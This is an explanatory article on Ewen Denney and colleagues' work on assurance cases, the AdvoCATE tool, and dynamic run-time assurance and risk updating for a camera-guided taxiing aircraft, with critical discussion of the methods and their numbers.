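# Ewen Denney on assurance cases and dynamic assurance for machine-learning systems

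## Assurance cases and the AdvoCATE tool

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is fit for its purpose in a stated setting. Engineers call it a safety case when its top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. Ewen Denney, a computer scientist at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, studies how to build these cases, automate part of the work, and keep them accurate once the system is running. Denney works for a contractor, KBR (earlier SGT), and *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (NASA, 2020) lists Denney in the centre's Robust Software Engineering area.

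Ganesh Pai, Denney's colleague at Ames, co-wrote almost everything described here. Josef Pohl and Iain Whiteside helped develop the software tool, AdvoCATE, and Reece Clothier of Boeing worked with Denney and Pai on assurance cases for small drones. Ibrahim Habli of the University of York has also written with Denney, and is the lead author on the main criticism discussed below.

### Why drones needed a safety case

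Safety cases spread after 1990, when the report on the Piper Alpha disaster in the North Sea recommended them for offshore installations. Civil aviation had less need of them because the regulator publishes detailed rules and minimum performance standards for ordinary aircraft, and the manufacturer shows compliance.

Small unmanned aircraft did not fit that scheme. Clothier, Denney and Pai explain in *Making a Risk Informed Safety Case for Small Unmanned Aircraft System Operations* (2017) that rules written for piloted aircraft hindered cost-effective drone flights, while the technology changed too quickly for new standards to keep up. Regulators therefore restricted where and how drones could fly, and asked anyone who wanted an exemption for a full safety justification. The standard it must meet varies by country. British and Australian regulators want risk to be as low as reasonably practicable.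 The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants compliance with its rules and with any applicable target level of safety, which is the highest acceptable probability of harm per unit of operation.

The arrangement was meant to be temporary but has lasted. ASSURE's *A19 Final Report* (2021), written for the FAA, predicted that safety cases would remain a common route to approval for many years, and noted that the cases the FAA received varied significantly.

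### One danger, two diagrams

Denney and Pai draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that links claims (called goals), reasoning strategies, context and evidence. A strategy describes how narrower claims support a broader one. Evidence appears at the bottom of the diagram, while context, assumptions and justifications appear at the side. A small diamond marks a claim or strategy that still needs to be developed.

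Denney and Pai (2018) formally define the notation in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*. The nodes form a finite forest in which every root is a goal. Only goals and strategies have outgoing links, and a goal can link to another goal only through a strategy, so the author must explain why the smaller claims suffice. Practitioners often break this last rule, and the tool can relax it.

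One of their examples concerns a drone crossing a corridor of airspace while a ground radar watches for other aircraft. The top claim is that the avoidance function acceptably avoids intruder aircraft in the corridor. One context node defines acceptable avoidance performance and another describes the airspace. The strategy divides the function by how it is implemented, which gives two sub-claims:

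- The procedures are adequate. The evidence includes numbered items in the operating procedures, among them the rule that a drone may enter the corridor only when the radar shows no intruder.
- The equipment is adequate. Here the evidence is that the drone carries a transponder that transmits its altitude.

The fragment also records the assumptions that the drone is airworthy and that the radar reliably detects and tracks intruders. The argument depends heavily on the second assumption, and a separate module of the full case covers detection. The evidence for the first sub-claim is also weaker than it looks, because it shows that the rule exists but not whether crews follow it.

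A bow tie diagram treats the same danger as a sequence of events, from the causes of a hazard, through the hazard, to its consequences, with the barriers on each path. In *Model-driven Development of Safety Architectures*, Denney, Pai and Whiteside draw one for a different operation, in which several small drones flew beyond their pilots' sight. The hazard is the flying itself, a normal activity that could do harm. The diagram has a threat on the left, a manned aircraft entering the area. The top event, in the middle, is the point at which control is lost, which here means that the drone and the manned aircraft are no longer safely separated. The consequence, on the right, is a midair collision. The barriers between the threat and the top event are avoidance manoeuvres, an independent means of aborting the flight, and emergency procedures. Further actions by the pilots are the barriers between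 the top event and the collision.

Each barrier has an integrity, the probability that it does its job in a given scenario and operating context. (Denney and colleagues write it the other way up, as the likelihood of a dangerous failure.) If barriers fail independently, the probability of one path is

P(path) = P(threat) × (1 − b₁) × (1 − b₂) × …

where b₁ and b₂ are the integrities. When two paths lead to the same consequence, the calculation adds their probabilities and subtracts the probability that both occur. Multiplying by severity gives the residual risk, the risk left after all the barriers.

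Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intruder appears on one flight in 100 and that two barriers each work nine times in ten. If the barriers fail independently, the probability that an intruder appears and both fail is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. If both depend on the same radar and always fail together, the probability is one in 1,000, which is ten times higher.

A bow tie shows the order of events and the amount of risk reduction, but gives no reason to believe that a barrier works. Clothier and colleagues therefore pair bow ties with GSN arguments, which give the reasons and expose the assumptions but have no sequence or probabilities. The bow ties are the basis for the risk figures, and the arguments provide the rationale. The two connect at the barriers. For example, "ground-based surveillance" is a single box in a bow tie, and its fitness for purpose is the top claim of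 an argument about radar coverage, the blind cone above the antenna and the safety officer's display.

### What AdvoCATE does

Real assurance cases are large. One part of the safety case for the Swift, an unmanned aircraft under development at Ames, had more than 500 elements. Denney, Pai and Pohl introduced the Assurance Case Automation Toolset in *AdvoCATE* (2012) because building such cases by hand is slow and costly. The toolset began as a GSN editor with some automation, and later versions added hazard tables and bow-tie diagrams.

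The engineer starts with a hazard log. Denney and Pai (2017), in *Technology and Tool Development to Support Safety and Mission Assurance*, show a sample row for a drone meeting a general-aviation aircraft. A near miss starts at risk level 2B, where 2 means hazardous and B means probable. A collision starts at 1B, where 1 means catastrophic. With detect-and-avoid and flight termination in place, both end at 2D, where D is two steps less likely than B.

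Safety requirements follow from the hazards, and an evidence log records test results, analyses and datasheets. The last input is the safety architecture, a model that combines a system's bow ties and computes how far its barriers reduce risk. Teams usually draw each bow tie separately, and the diagrams become inconsistent. In the drone operation, the intruding aircraft was a threat in one diagram and the top event in another, and the two diagrams shared several barriers. AdvoCATE stores each event and barrier once and treats every bow tie as a view of the shared model, so a change to an event or barrier appears in every diagram that includes it.

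**Arguments from tables.** A pattern is an argument with blanks to fill in. In the hazard pattern that Denney and Pai used for the Swift, the claim that hazard {h} is mitigated is supported, roughly, by the claims that its lower-level hazards are mitigated and its causes and modes are managed. For each of these there is a mitigation {m}, which is supported by the claim that safety requirement {r} holds. A loop in the pattern lets hazards contain other hazards to any depth.

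The values come from a table derived from the hazard log. Each row holds some new entries and a join point, the place in the growing argument where they attach. The software starts with nothing and takes the rows in turn. For each row it copies the relevant piece of the pattern, fills in the blanks and attaches the result. One branch of the Swift argument grows like this:

| Attaches under | New entry | What the tool adds |
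|---|---|---|
| (start) | HR1.4, avionics system failure | Claim: hazard HR1.4 is mitigated |
| HR1.4 | HR1.4.5, flight-critical system failure | Claim: hazard HR1.4.5 is mitigated |
| HR1.4.5 | HR1.4.5.3, loss of Bank A | Claim: hazard HR1.4.5.3 is mitigated |
| HR1.4.5.3 | C1.4.5.3-1, electrical overload | Claim: this cause is managed |
| C1.4.5.3-1 | Wire sizing; requirement RG2.1.7 | Strategy: argue by wire sizing. Claim: RG2.1.7 holds |

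Requirement RG2.1.7 requires wires to bear the rated load plus a safety margin. A second pattern starts with this kind of claim, "safety requirement {r} holds", and links it to verification results, so it continues where the first pattern ends. In another branch, the claim generated for a switch stuck open has nothing beneath it, because the excerpt from the log lists no mitigation for that failure. Colleagues at Ames used the same method on a model of a twin-engine transport aircraft and turned more than 500 requirements into an argument of over 2,000 nodes.

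**Fragments from formal proofs.** Some claims about software can be proved mathematically. AUTOCERT, a verification tool that Denney helped to develop, checks source code against formal requirements. In the Swift case, one claim was that the autopilot code controlling the ailerons was correct. The engineer first supplies a formal version of the claim, in this case that a particular output variable is a desired aileron value. AUTOCERT breaks this into verification conditions, an automated theorem prover proves them, and AdvoCATE turns the steps into a branch of the argument with the proofs as evidence. The branch also includes the claim that the formal statement is a valid rendering of the informal one, which no theorem prover can settle and which citing the proof alone would have hidden.

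An engineer can fold a finished part of an argument into a single node and reopen it later. A folded node still counts as undeveloped if anything inside it is undeveloped, so folding does not hide gaps. Engineers can also tag nodes, for instance with a hazard, a risk level or a regulation, and search by tag. When Denney and Pai searched part of the Swift case for claims tied to regulations, they found two fragments, neither yet supported by evidence. They also checked whether every claim in that part eventually led to evidence. Some did not, and the tool listed them.

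The 2012 paper counts 533 nodes in the Swift fragment. Of its 220 claims, 157 were developed, a coverage of 0.71. Coverage measures how much of the argument exists, which is useful to a project manager but is very little evidence of safety. The counts of 107 strategies, five assumptions and three justifications are more revealing. GSN does not require a justification for every strategy, but by these counts the authors had written down a separate reason for very few of their inferences.

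AdvoCATE produces a set of linked records and generates reports, tables and to-do lists from them. An auditor can follow the links from a hazard to a mitigation, a requirement and a test result, or in the other direction.

### A case that went to the regulator

NASA has been developing a traffic management system for low-flying drones, and testing it meant flying a fleet of them, some beyond their pilots' sight. The flights were limited to 700 feet over a sparsely populated part of California's Central Valley, with a few small airports nearby. Existing rules did not allow such flights, so the project needed approval from the FAA, which required a safety case. Denney, Pai and Whiteside built one around bow-tie diagrams, with structured arguments for the radar surveillance and avoidance functions. The regulators wanted an overall picture of how the barriers reduced risk, along with detail on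 particular barriers such as the radar, and they approved the flights. As far as Denney and colleagues know, this was the first approval for flying several drones out of sight over populated land in shared US airspace.

In 2013 a NASA mission flew drones off Alaska to study Arctic ice, using an air-defence radar to keep them clear of other aircraft. Denney and Pai, in *Automated Assurance Cases*, report that the FAA accepted the safety case and granted the certificates. They add that the document was primarily a report, that the FAA did not require an explicit argument, and that they were still preparing one, so it was not a GSN diagram that persuaded the FAA.

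### Do safety cases make anything safer?

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, find the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases weak. The most relevant study they cite, by Rinehart and colleagues in 2017, relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. They call accounts of big projects that used safety cases "little more than detailed anecdotes". There are credible alternatives, such as detailed standards for each domain, and the money spent on a safety case could be spent on something else. They also take seriously the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's concern about confirmation bias, that people who have to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for ways it is unsafe.

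They do not conclude that safety cases are useless, noting that accidents are rare, companies guard their data, and most other safety methods lack good evidence too. They want researchers to state how a safety case is supposed to change what engineers do, and then compare it with alternatives. Their worked example compares three approaches for one piece of airborne software: a GSN safety case, a hazard log showing tolerable risks, and the paperwork required under the aviation software standard DO-178C. Researchers would gauge how well the engineers understood the hazards, then count software-related safety events over five years. One of their hypotheses is that a more rigorous argument would help little with conventional wheel-braking software but more with an unmanned aircraft that taxis itself.

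Later work has not run that comparison. *A Family-Based Approach to Safety Cases for Controlled Airspaces* (2025) describes a method that, like Denney and Pai's patterns, generates safety cases for specific drone flights from one parameterized case. Its case study shows that the method can produce these cases, but not whether the flights are safer.

For new kinds of drone flight, the criticism applies less to writing a safety case at all, because the main alternative, a detailed standard, did not yet exist. It applies more to the diagrams and software, because nobody has measured what they add and the Alaskan approval suggests that a good report could be enough without them. Denney and Pai present the benefits of automation as a hypothesis, based partly on their own experience, and their 2018 paper does not measure time saved or errors avoided. Denney also told NASA that he and Pai had built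 safety cases but had no personal experience of evaluating them.

Automation is clearly useful for keeping records consistent. The tool can regenerate the affected argument when a requirement changes, and it can find claims that lack evidence. It cannot assess whether the argument is good. Its basic checks cover how the diagram is structured and place almost no constraint on the words in the boxes, so "the radar reliably detects intruders" and "the radar never detects intruders" both pass.

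The published examples contain small instances of the problem. The Swift hazard log numbers the requirement for locking fasteners RF.166, but the table prepared from it has RG.166, and the generated argument repeats the error. In the sample row for the encounter with another aircraft, the severity of a collision falls from catastrophic to hazardous once the safeguards are in place. Detect-and-avoid should make a collision less likely, but it is hard to see how it would reduce its severity. These are probably slips in preparing the illustrations, but both occur in well-formed structures, and someone has to read the content to notice them.

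Habli and colleagues also worry that automation could remove what makes safety cases useful, since they may work by making engineers think hard about their system. Engineers still have to think when they fill in a hazard table. But in a generated argument, nobody has to write out the step from hazard to requirement, where someone might object that thicker wires do not deal with every overload.

### Static and dynamic cases

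Another complaint is that a company gets its safety case approved and then forgets about it. Denney calls this unfair as a criticism of the method, but accepts that it describes common practice: "Traditionally, a safety case is a static thing." A static case describes the system as its designers understood it before it entered service. The owners of a dynamic assurance case keep it up to date with data from the system in operation. Denney says it should govern what people do, and they should revise it as they learn more about the hazards and how well the mitigations work.

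AdvoCATE did not yet do this in 2018. Denney and Pai described a case that evolves through four stages, from a preliminary version to an operational one, but the assurance method in that paper stopped at the decision to put a system into service. In 2020 they still listed updating from operational information as one of their goals for the tool, and a display of live indicators came later. The Alaskan mission had already shown the need, since its safety case required the team to track hazards and monitor operations to check its assumptions.

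A static case simply states the assumption that the radar reliably detects intruders. To keep checking that assumption, someone has to choose a quantity to measure during flights and decide in advance what value would mean the assumption no longer holds. For a radar, engineers can count missed detections against known traffic. Choosing a quantity is harder for a machine-learning component, because its accuracy can fall when conditions differ from its training data, and in flight there is often no correct answer to compare its output with.

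## Measuring confidence in a machine-learning system while it runs

Denney and Pai studied this problem with Erfan Asaadi, a colleague at Ames, using an unmanned aircraft that steers itself along a runway with a camera. DARPA, the US defence research agency, and the Air Force Research Laboratory funded the work, and industrial partners supplied the system. Engineers call it a learning-enabled system because it has at least one component produced by machine learning.

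### An aircraft that taxis by camera

A camera on the wing, pointed towards the aircraft's nose, sends images to a neural network with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. The network estimates the cross-track error and the heading error. The cross-track error is the sideways distance between the nose wheel and the runway centerline, with a sign for left or right. The heading error is the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway's. A conventional controller steers by these estimates, so a wrong estimate produces a wrong steering command.

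Engineers can test the network before deployment and put the results in the assurance case. But a small average error in clear weather does not show whether the current estimate is right when a shadow lies across the centerline. The network outputs a number for every image, good or bad, without indicating when that number may be wrong. A GSN argument is meant for human readers, and an aircraft that has to react within seconds needs a measure of confidence it can compute.

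Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, therefore add a computed quantity to the case. They start from an assurance property, a precise statement about the system that could also stand as a claim in the argument. Here the property is that the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the centerline. The assurance measure is the computed probability that the property holds:

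Pr(|true cross-track error| < 2 m)

The industrial partners worked out the performance objectives with professional pilots. Keeping close to the centerline is strictly a reliability property, but it makes the aircraft more likely to stay on the pavement, which is the safety property. The paper does not address the separate problem of obstacles on the runway.

### Confidence from the argument

Denney had tried years before to quantify confidence by deriving it from the argument. Denney, Pai and Habli (2011), in *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases*, took the claim that a drone's autopilot correctly calculates the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The claim depends on a working air-data probe, a correct specification and a correct implementation. They turned these into a Bayesian network, a diagram whose links show how uncertain quantities depend on each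 other.

Each source of doubt gets a confidence between 0 and 1, a range divided into five bands from "very low" to "very high". Some values come from data, such as the 0.9 for a wind-tunnel calibration with a 90% confidence level. Others are somebody's judgment, such as the 0.9 for the proof that the code is correct. Confidence in a broader claim is the weighted average of the confidence in its parts, with some spread around it.

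Graydon and Holloway (2016), of NASA's Langley Research Center, examined this method and eleven others in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, and found cases in which nine of the twelve gave implausible results. One problem with the 2011 method is that it averages confidence across premises. Graydon and Holloway imagine that all the evidence comes from a different system, so the context is completely wrong. In the 2011 example, context accounts for half the confidence in one of the three premises. If confidence in the context is zero and everything else stays at 0.9, that premise falls to 0.45 and the average is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.45) / 3 = 0.75, which is still in the "high" band even though the evidence is irrelevant.

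Asaadi and colleagues later objected that such methods assess the argument rather than the system, and that their reliance on subjective data makes them hard to validate. A more basic problem for a moving aircraft is that proofs and reviews do not change during a taxi run, so the confidence figure would be the same whether the centerline was clear or missing.

### Predicting the network's error

The next method used data from the neural network itself. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, a paper they first presented in 2019, predict how wrong the network is likely to be on each image. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates unknown values from known ones nearby. The known values are the network's errors on sample images for which a flight simulator supplied the true position. For a new image, the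 most likely error is

E′ = K(X′, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ E

where E lists the known errors, X the images that produced them, and X′ is the new image. K measures how similar two images are. The prediction is a weighted sum of the known errors, in which similar images generally count for more. The method also gives a variance, which is zero for the sample images and grows as a new image becomes less like any of them.

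Comparing whole images takes too much computation, so the team compared a reduced set of features that the neural network had extracted. They acknowledge that if the network extracts similar features from two very different images, the Gaussian process will treat those images as alike.

The network had trained on images from a clear noon. The team ran it on 5,600 images from clear and overcast noons and fitted the Gaussian process to 600 of them. On other images from the same conditions, 68% of the errors fell within one standard deviation of the prediction and 91% within two. A normal distribution would give 68% and 95%, so large errors were somewhat more common than the Gaussian process predicted. The standard deviations were noticeably larger in fog and at 6 pm, conditions that the sample did not include. The team suggests using such a rise as a warning that the images no longer resemble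 the training data.

The warning also appeared in conditions the model was supposed to cover. Uncertainty was high for about the first 350 images of a clear-noon run, and some actual errors there fell outside even the wider band. The team suspects that its 600 samples left gaps.

Even a perfect version would not show whether the 2-metre claim is true, because the aircraft can be three metres off the centerline while the network correctly estimates that distance. In 2019 the team left the connection between the network's accuracy and the aircraft's position for later work.

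### Modelling the whole aircraft

The 2020 paper makes that connection with a dynamic Bayesian network, which repeats the same small diagram at successive moments called time slices. Each slice contains five quantities:

- The true cross-track error, which the aircraft cannot observe. It has nine intervals, seven of them within 2 metres of the centerline and one on each side for everything beyond.
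- The neural network's estimate of the cross-track error, in six intervals.
- Its estimate of the heading error, in three intervals.
- The camera image.
- The yes-or-no output of an out-of-distribution detector, which flags images unlike the training data.

The links reflect how the aircraft moves. Its true position depends on its position one time slice earlier, because the aircraft has inertia, and on the earlier estimates, because the controller used them to steer. The current image is also evidence of its position, but much weaker evidence if the detector has flagged it.

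Asaadi and colleagues estimated the probabilities of moving between intervals from simulator runs. They trained 280 decision trees to relate images to positions. Each tree applies a series of simple tests to the image, and together the trees give a probability for each of the nine intervals. They had first used the Gaussian process for this, but it needed too much computation.

The assurance measure is the sum of the probabilities of the seven inner intervals, which was about 95% in the example shown. The model then forecasts six steps of 0.33 seconds each without new images, and the forecast should become less certain with each step. The team chose this horizon of about two seconds based on how long the aircraft would take to leave the side of the runway after crossing the 2-metre line.

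The claim fails once the probability of being 2 metres or more from the centerline reaches 0.3. The aircraft's contingency system combines the measure with a simple model of how likely the aircraft is to run off the side, then issues one of three commands: "stop", "slow down" or "continue". The 0.3 threshold is a trigger for caution, not an acceptable accident rate. The team set it using the industrial partners' engineering judgment, so that the aircraft would keep away from the edge without stopping too often.

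By the published rule, the claim would still hold when the model had no information about where the aircraft was. The model spreads its probability evenly when the observations are unlike the data it was built from, which Asaadi and colleagues count as an advantage. But if the nine intervals are equally likely, the two outer ones add up to 2/9, or 0.22, which is below the threshold of 0.3. The contingency system might catch this in some other way, but the paper leaves the details of that system to a separate article.

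### The simulator tests

The tests used a commercial flight simulator, in which the aircraft taxied at constant speed in clear or overcast weather at different times of day. The partners had trained two versions of the neural network, one on images from clear and overcast afternoons and the other on images from clear weather only. Asaadi and colleagues built the Bayesian models from about 37,000 other images, then tested the networks and models in conditions absent from the data used to develop either.

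They treated both the system's own estimate and the Bayesian model as yes-or-no tests of whether the aircraft was within 2 metres. Sensitivity is the share of cases within the limit that a test correctly passes, and specificity is the share of violations that it detects.

| Network trained on | Test condition | System's own estimate: sensitivity | System's own estimate: specificity | Bayesian model: sensitivity | Bayesian model: specificity |
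|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear at 07:30am | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear at 10:15am | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast at 07:30am | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear weather only | Overcast at 12:15pm | 1 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Clear weather only | Clear at 11:45am | 1 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.8 |

In "Overcast at 12:15pm", the system's own estimate caught one violation in 100. Its perfect sensitivity means little, because a device that always reported "within 2 metres" would have the same sensitivity. The Bayesian model caught 99 violations in 100, but it also raised a false alarm in one safe case out of five. On a working airfield, many of those alarms could cause needless stops. In "Clear at 11:45am", the Bayesian model missed one violation in five, while the system's own estimate missed four in five.

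Asaadi and colleagues are only "cautiously optimistic" about these results, which seems right. They do not give the number of violations behind each rate, so it is hard to know how much the perfect scores mean. It is also unclear from their description whether the 37,000 images for both Bayesian models included overcast afternoons. If they did, the model had data on overcast weather that the second network lacked, which may explain some of its advantage. All the results come from simulation, so they apply to a real runway only if the simulated images represent it well. Even in the simulator, the team had trouble getting enough useful data.

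### Monitors, and who checks them

Engineers already had run-time monitors, which take values from a system as it runs and check whether a stated property holds. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) presents such checking as a way to prevent unintended behaviour. The Assured Autonomy website describes a demonstration based on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, in which run-time monitoring intervened after a simulated defect in the learning component.

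An assurance measure is a kind of monitor, but it gives the probability that the property holds, and it covers the future as well, whereas monitors typically cover only the present. It can also combine several sources of information, including ordinary monitors such as the out-of-distribution detector. In the overcast test, a monitor that only compared the network's estimate with the 2-metre limit would have performed exactly like the system's own estimate in the table. A monitor with an independent position sensor might have done much better, so some of the assurance measure's benefit comes from having a second source of information and not from the probabilities.

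A component that checks a machine-learning system needs assurance too. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023), which Pai co-wrote, describes a common aviation design in which a simple monitor can disconnect a complex function. Engineers might develop the monitor to level A, the most rigorous standard, and the complex function only to level C. This makes sense as long as the monitor is easy to verify. But a simple range check may not be enough to judge whether a machine-learning output is safe, and anything added to the monitor makes it harder to verify.

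The Bayesian model only partly fits this design. Asaadi and colleagues point out that it is far simpler than the neural network and can be inspected. But it includes 280 decision trees fitted to images, so it also depends on representative training data. The 2020 paper tests how well the model performs and leaves the reliability of its software for later work.

### How good the network has to be

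The 2019 experiment had no accuracy requirement to test the network against. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how to derive such a requirement from a safety target. Pai's example is a different system, which warns the crew when a taxiing aircraft approaches a restricted area and uses a neural network to detect the No Entry sign in camera images.

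The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The network examines 12 images, and the software confirms a sign if at least six contain a detection, so a failure takes seven or more misses. If each image has the same probability p of a miss, independent of the others, then

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result reaches the target when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the limit at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 0.5 in 10,000. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten can therefore meet a target of 2 in 10,000. Pai also calculates that engineers would need at least 26,393 independent, representative images to estimate the network's error rate to within 0.012, with at most a one-in-1,000 chance of being further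 out.

Pai argues that the independence assumption is justified, but glare that hides a sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, the network would either detect the sign in all 12 images or miss it in all 12. A miss rate of one in ten per image would then cause a failure on one approach in ten, which is 500 times the target.

This kind of requirement covers average performance, which engineers can check before approval. The assurance measure applies to one aircraft over the next two seconds. Pai does not apply the method to the taxiing network, and its 0.3 threshold is still a matter of judgment.

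### The measure inside the assurance case

Developers often keep design-time and run-time evidence apart, and according to *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), this leads to fragmented arguments that are hard to maintain. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Asaadi, Denney and colleagues (2020) propose a system architecture to support assurance during operation, with the dynamic assurance case as its general framework. Slides by Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), also titled *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, include run-time risk assessment in such a case, along with the structured argument and the safety architecture. For the taxiing aircraft, a display shows the forecast position, the probability of a violation, any anomaly in the input and the resulting action. The anomalies in their examples include shadows, an obscured centerline and a runway intersection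 with no centerline.

The slides also connect live data to the argument. An engineer can attach a condition to a piece of evidence, such as a limit on how unusual the current input may be, and AdvoCATE colours the evidence green, orange or red according to the data. The colours spread upwards to the claims, and a claim is green only if all its sub-claims are green. Under the strict version of the rules, one red sub-claim makes the parent red, so good evidence cannot offset bad evidence as it could in the averages of 2011. Under the permissive version, a single green sub-claim keeps the parent from turning red, so good evidence could again offset bad evidence.

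These colours can change during a mission, but Asaadi and colleagues think the argument itself should change only between missions, because its readers are people. Denney and Pai's *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) uses safety measurements to revise the risk assessment in the same taxiing example.

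## Updating the safety case from operating data

The assurance measure covers the next two seconds of one taxi run, but revising the safety case takes data from many runs. Denney, Habli and Pai proposed such revisions in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015). They wanted engineers to keep questioning the safety argument after approval and to find its weaknesses before an accident.

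Their approach has three principles. Engineers should compute their confidence in the safety case and use that confidence to make decisions. The case should be formal enough for software to process. Software should make the changes it can and assign the rest to people as tasks.

The lifecycle is a loop of four steps: identify the remaining doubts in the safety case, monitor data that bear on them, analyse the effect on confidence, and respond by changing the argument or the system. The 2015 paper uses an aviation example, but the loop would also work for the drone corridor described earlier. Suppose the corridor's safety case assumes light traffic. If measured traffic rose above a set limit, the software could remove the branch of the argument that relies on this assumption and flag the evidence for an engineer to re-examine.

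Denney and Pai later pointed out that this kind of monitoring can show that part of an argument no longer holds, but not how much more dangerous the system has become. In a 2023 talk, they and Jonathan Menzies also said that arguments should not need frequent updates, because an argument that has to change after the system enters service was invalid to begin with. Their later work therefore concentrates on revising the risk figures.

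### How an accident-free record hides risk

Practical drift is a gradual, unnoticed rise in risk as operators relax safety measures without seeing any accident. Denney and Pai describe how it could happen with the taxiing aircraft. To get more aircraft through in good weather, operators might let them stray further from the centerline, or wait longer before disengaging the neural network when an aircraft is off course. If traffic moves faster and nothing bad happens, they continue the new practice and relax further, without intending to undermine safety. Denney and Pai compare this to keeping up with traffic that is over the speed limit.

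An accident-free record is weak evidence against drift because accidents are rare anyway. If the probability of running off the side of the runway were 1.6 in 100,000 per taxi operation, an airport would have a 98% chance of completing 1,000 operations without this happening. If the risk became 15 times higher, the chance would still be 79%.

Barriers fail far more often than accidents happen, so their failures can reveal a change much sooner. The 2024 method counts these failures and uses them to calculate the risk of an accident.

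### Measures, metrics and indicators

A measure is something engineers can observe directly, such as the aircraft's position. They calculate a metric from one or more measures. A safety indicator is a metric with a threshold and a period or number of operations over which to count. Each indicator links to part of the safety case, which may be an event or barrier in the safety architecture, a claim or assumption in the argument, a requirement, or a piece of evidence. Denney and Pai call the whole linked collection a safety measurement basis.

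Some indicators come directly from a target. If the target level of safety is one overrun per million taxi operations, the indicator is at most one overrun in a million operations. That rate takes too long to measure to be much use on its own, so engineers also need indicators for more frequent events. The 2023 talk gives a series of metrics for an aircraft that lands by camera, from the number of short landings per 10,000, through altitude violations and navigation failures, to the accuracy of the network's image detections in testing.

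Denney and Pai's main example for the taxiing aircraft is perception failover, a barrier that disengages the neural network when the aircraft deviates too far. The barrier failed in 8 of 32 tests (all figures are illustrative), so its estimated integrity is 0.75. They add one standard deviation to get 0.825, which they turn into an indicator of no more than two failures in ten operations.

Ten operations are too few for this threshold to work well. A barrier that performed exactly as in testing would exceed the threshold 47% of the time. If the failure rate rose to 40%, the barrier would still stay within the threshold about one time in six.

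Operators should not change the metric when they relax the barrier. If they decide to disengage the network later than the safety case requires, each late disengagement should still count as a failure. Otherwise the data would no longer show the drift from the safety case once late disengagement became normal practice.

### Revising the estimate

The 2023 talk had a simple rule for updating probability estimates. If an event has probability p, engineers expect about kp occurrences in the next k missions, and they update the estimate only if the count exceeds kp rounded to the nearest integer. This rounding can hide drift. With p = 0.05 and k = 12, they expect 0.6 occurrences and tolerate one, so an event that happened once in every 12 missions would never trigger an update, even though it would be two-thirds more frequent than expected.

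The 2024 paper uses Bayesian updating instead, so every observation counts. A Beta distribution represents the uncertainty about a probability. After s successes and f failures in testing, the distribution for the barrier's integrity is Beta(s, f), with mean s/(s + f). If the barrier then succeeds y times and fails x times in operation, the updated distribution is

Beta(s + y, f + x), with mean (s + y) / (s + f + y + x)

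Engineers put the new mean into the safety architecture to recalculate the probability of the accident. They then divide this estimate by its approved baseline or target to get the risk ratio. A ratio above 1 means risk has increased. A line fitted to successive ratios shows whether risk is rising or falling, and how quickly.

### The worked example

An aircraft taxis at 25 knots at dusk, on a wet runway with low visibility and no crosswind. It may leave the centerline if its controller malfunctions or something obscures the runway markings. Four barriers, including perception failover, should keep it within the permitted distance of the centerline. If they fail, emergency braking should keep it on the runway.

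The tests give perception failover a distribution of Beta(24, 8), with mean 0.75. After deployment, operators relax the barrier, and it fails in four of the next ten operations. The new distribution is Beta(30, 12), with mean 0.714.

Denney and Pai also revise the probability of obscured markings. They start with Beta(10, 190), which has a mean of 0.05, and reason that the markings must have been obscured on the four occasions when the barrier failed. The updated distribution is Beta(14, 196), with a mean of 0.067.

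Finally, operators allow the aircraft to stray further from the centerline, which delays emergency braking and reduces that barrier's integrity to 0.96.

| | Approved baseline | After operators relax perception failover | After operators also relax emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of perception failover | 0.75 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| Probability of obscured markings | 0.05 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
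| Probability of an overrun, per 100,000 operations | 1.60 | 2.39 | about 24 |
| Risk category | 4D (low) | 4D (low) | 4C (medium) |

The first relaxation gives a risk ratio of 2.386 / 1.5998, or about 1.49. Risk has risen by about half, but the category does not change, and Denney and Pai conclude that the modification may be acceptably safe. The second relaxation changes the category and breaches the target, although there may have been no overruns.

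The 2023 talk proposes that if the estimate has risen but is still below the target, the operator can improve the barriers or accept the risk. If it is above the target, the operator should stop operating. Accepting every increase below the target would allow the kind of drift the method is meant to detect, so the trend in the risk ratio matters even while each estimate looks tolerable.

### Problems with the numbers

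In the example, Denney and Pai count operations in which the barrier was never needed as successes. They subtract the failures from all operations in these conditions, which gives six successes. But when they update the probability of obscured markings, they treat the markings as visible in the same six operations. If the markings were visible, there was no reason to disengage the network in those operations, and the barrier failed all four times the aircraft needed it.

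Correcting this increases the risk ratio. If the aircraft needed the barrier four times, its distribution becomes Beta(24, 12), with mean 0.667, and the ratio is about 1.7. If the markings were obscured in all ten operations, their probability rises to 0.095 and the ratio is about 2.1. (Both figures assume that probabilities multiply along each path, as in the bow tie calculation described earlier.)

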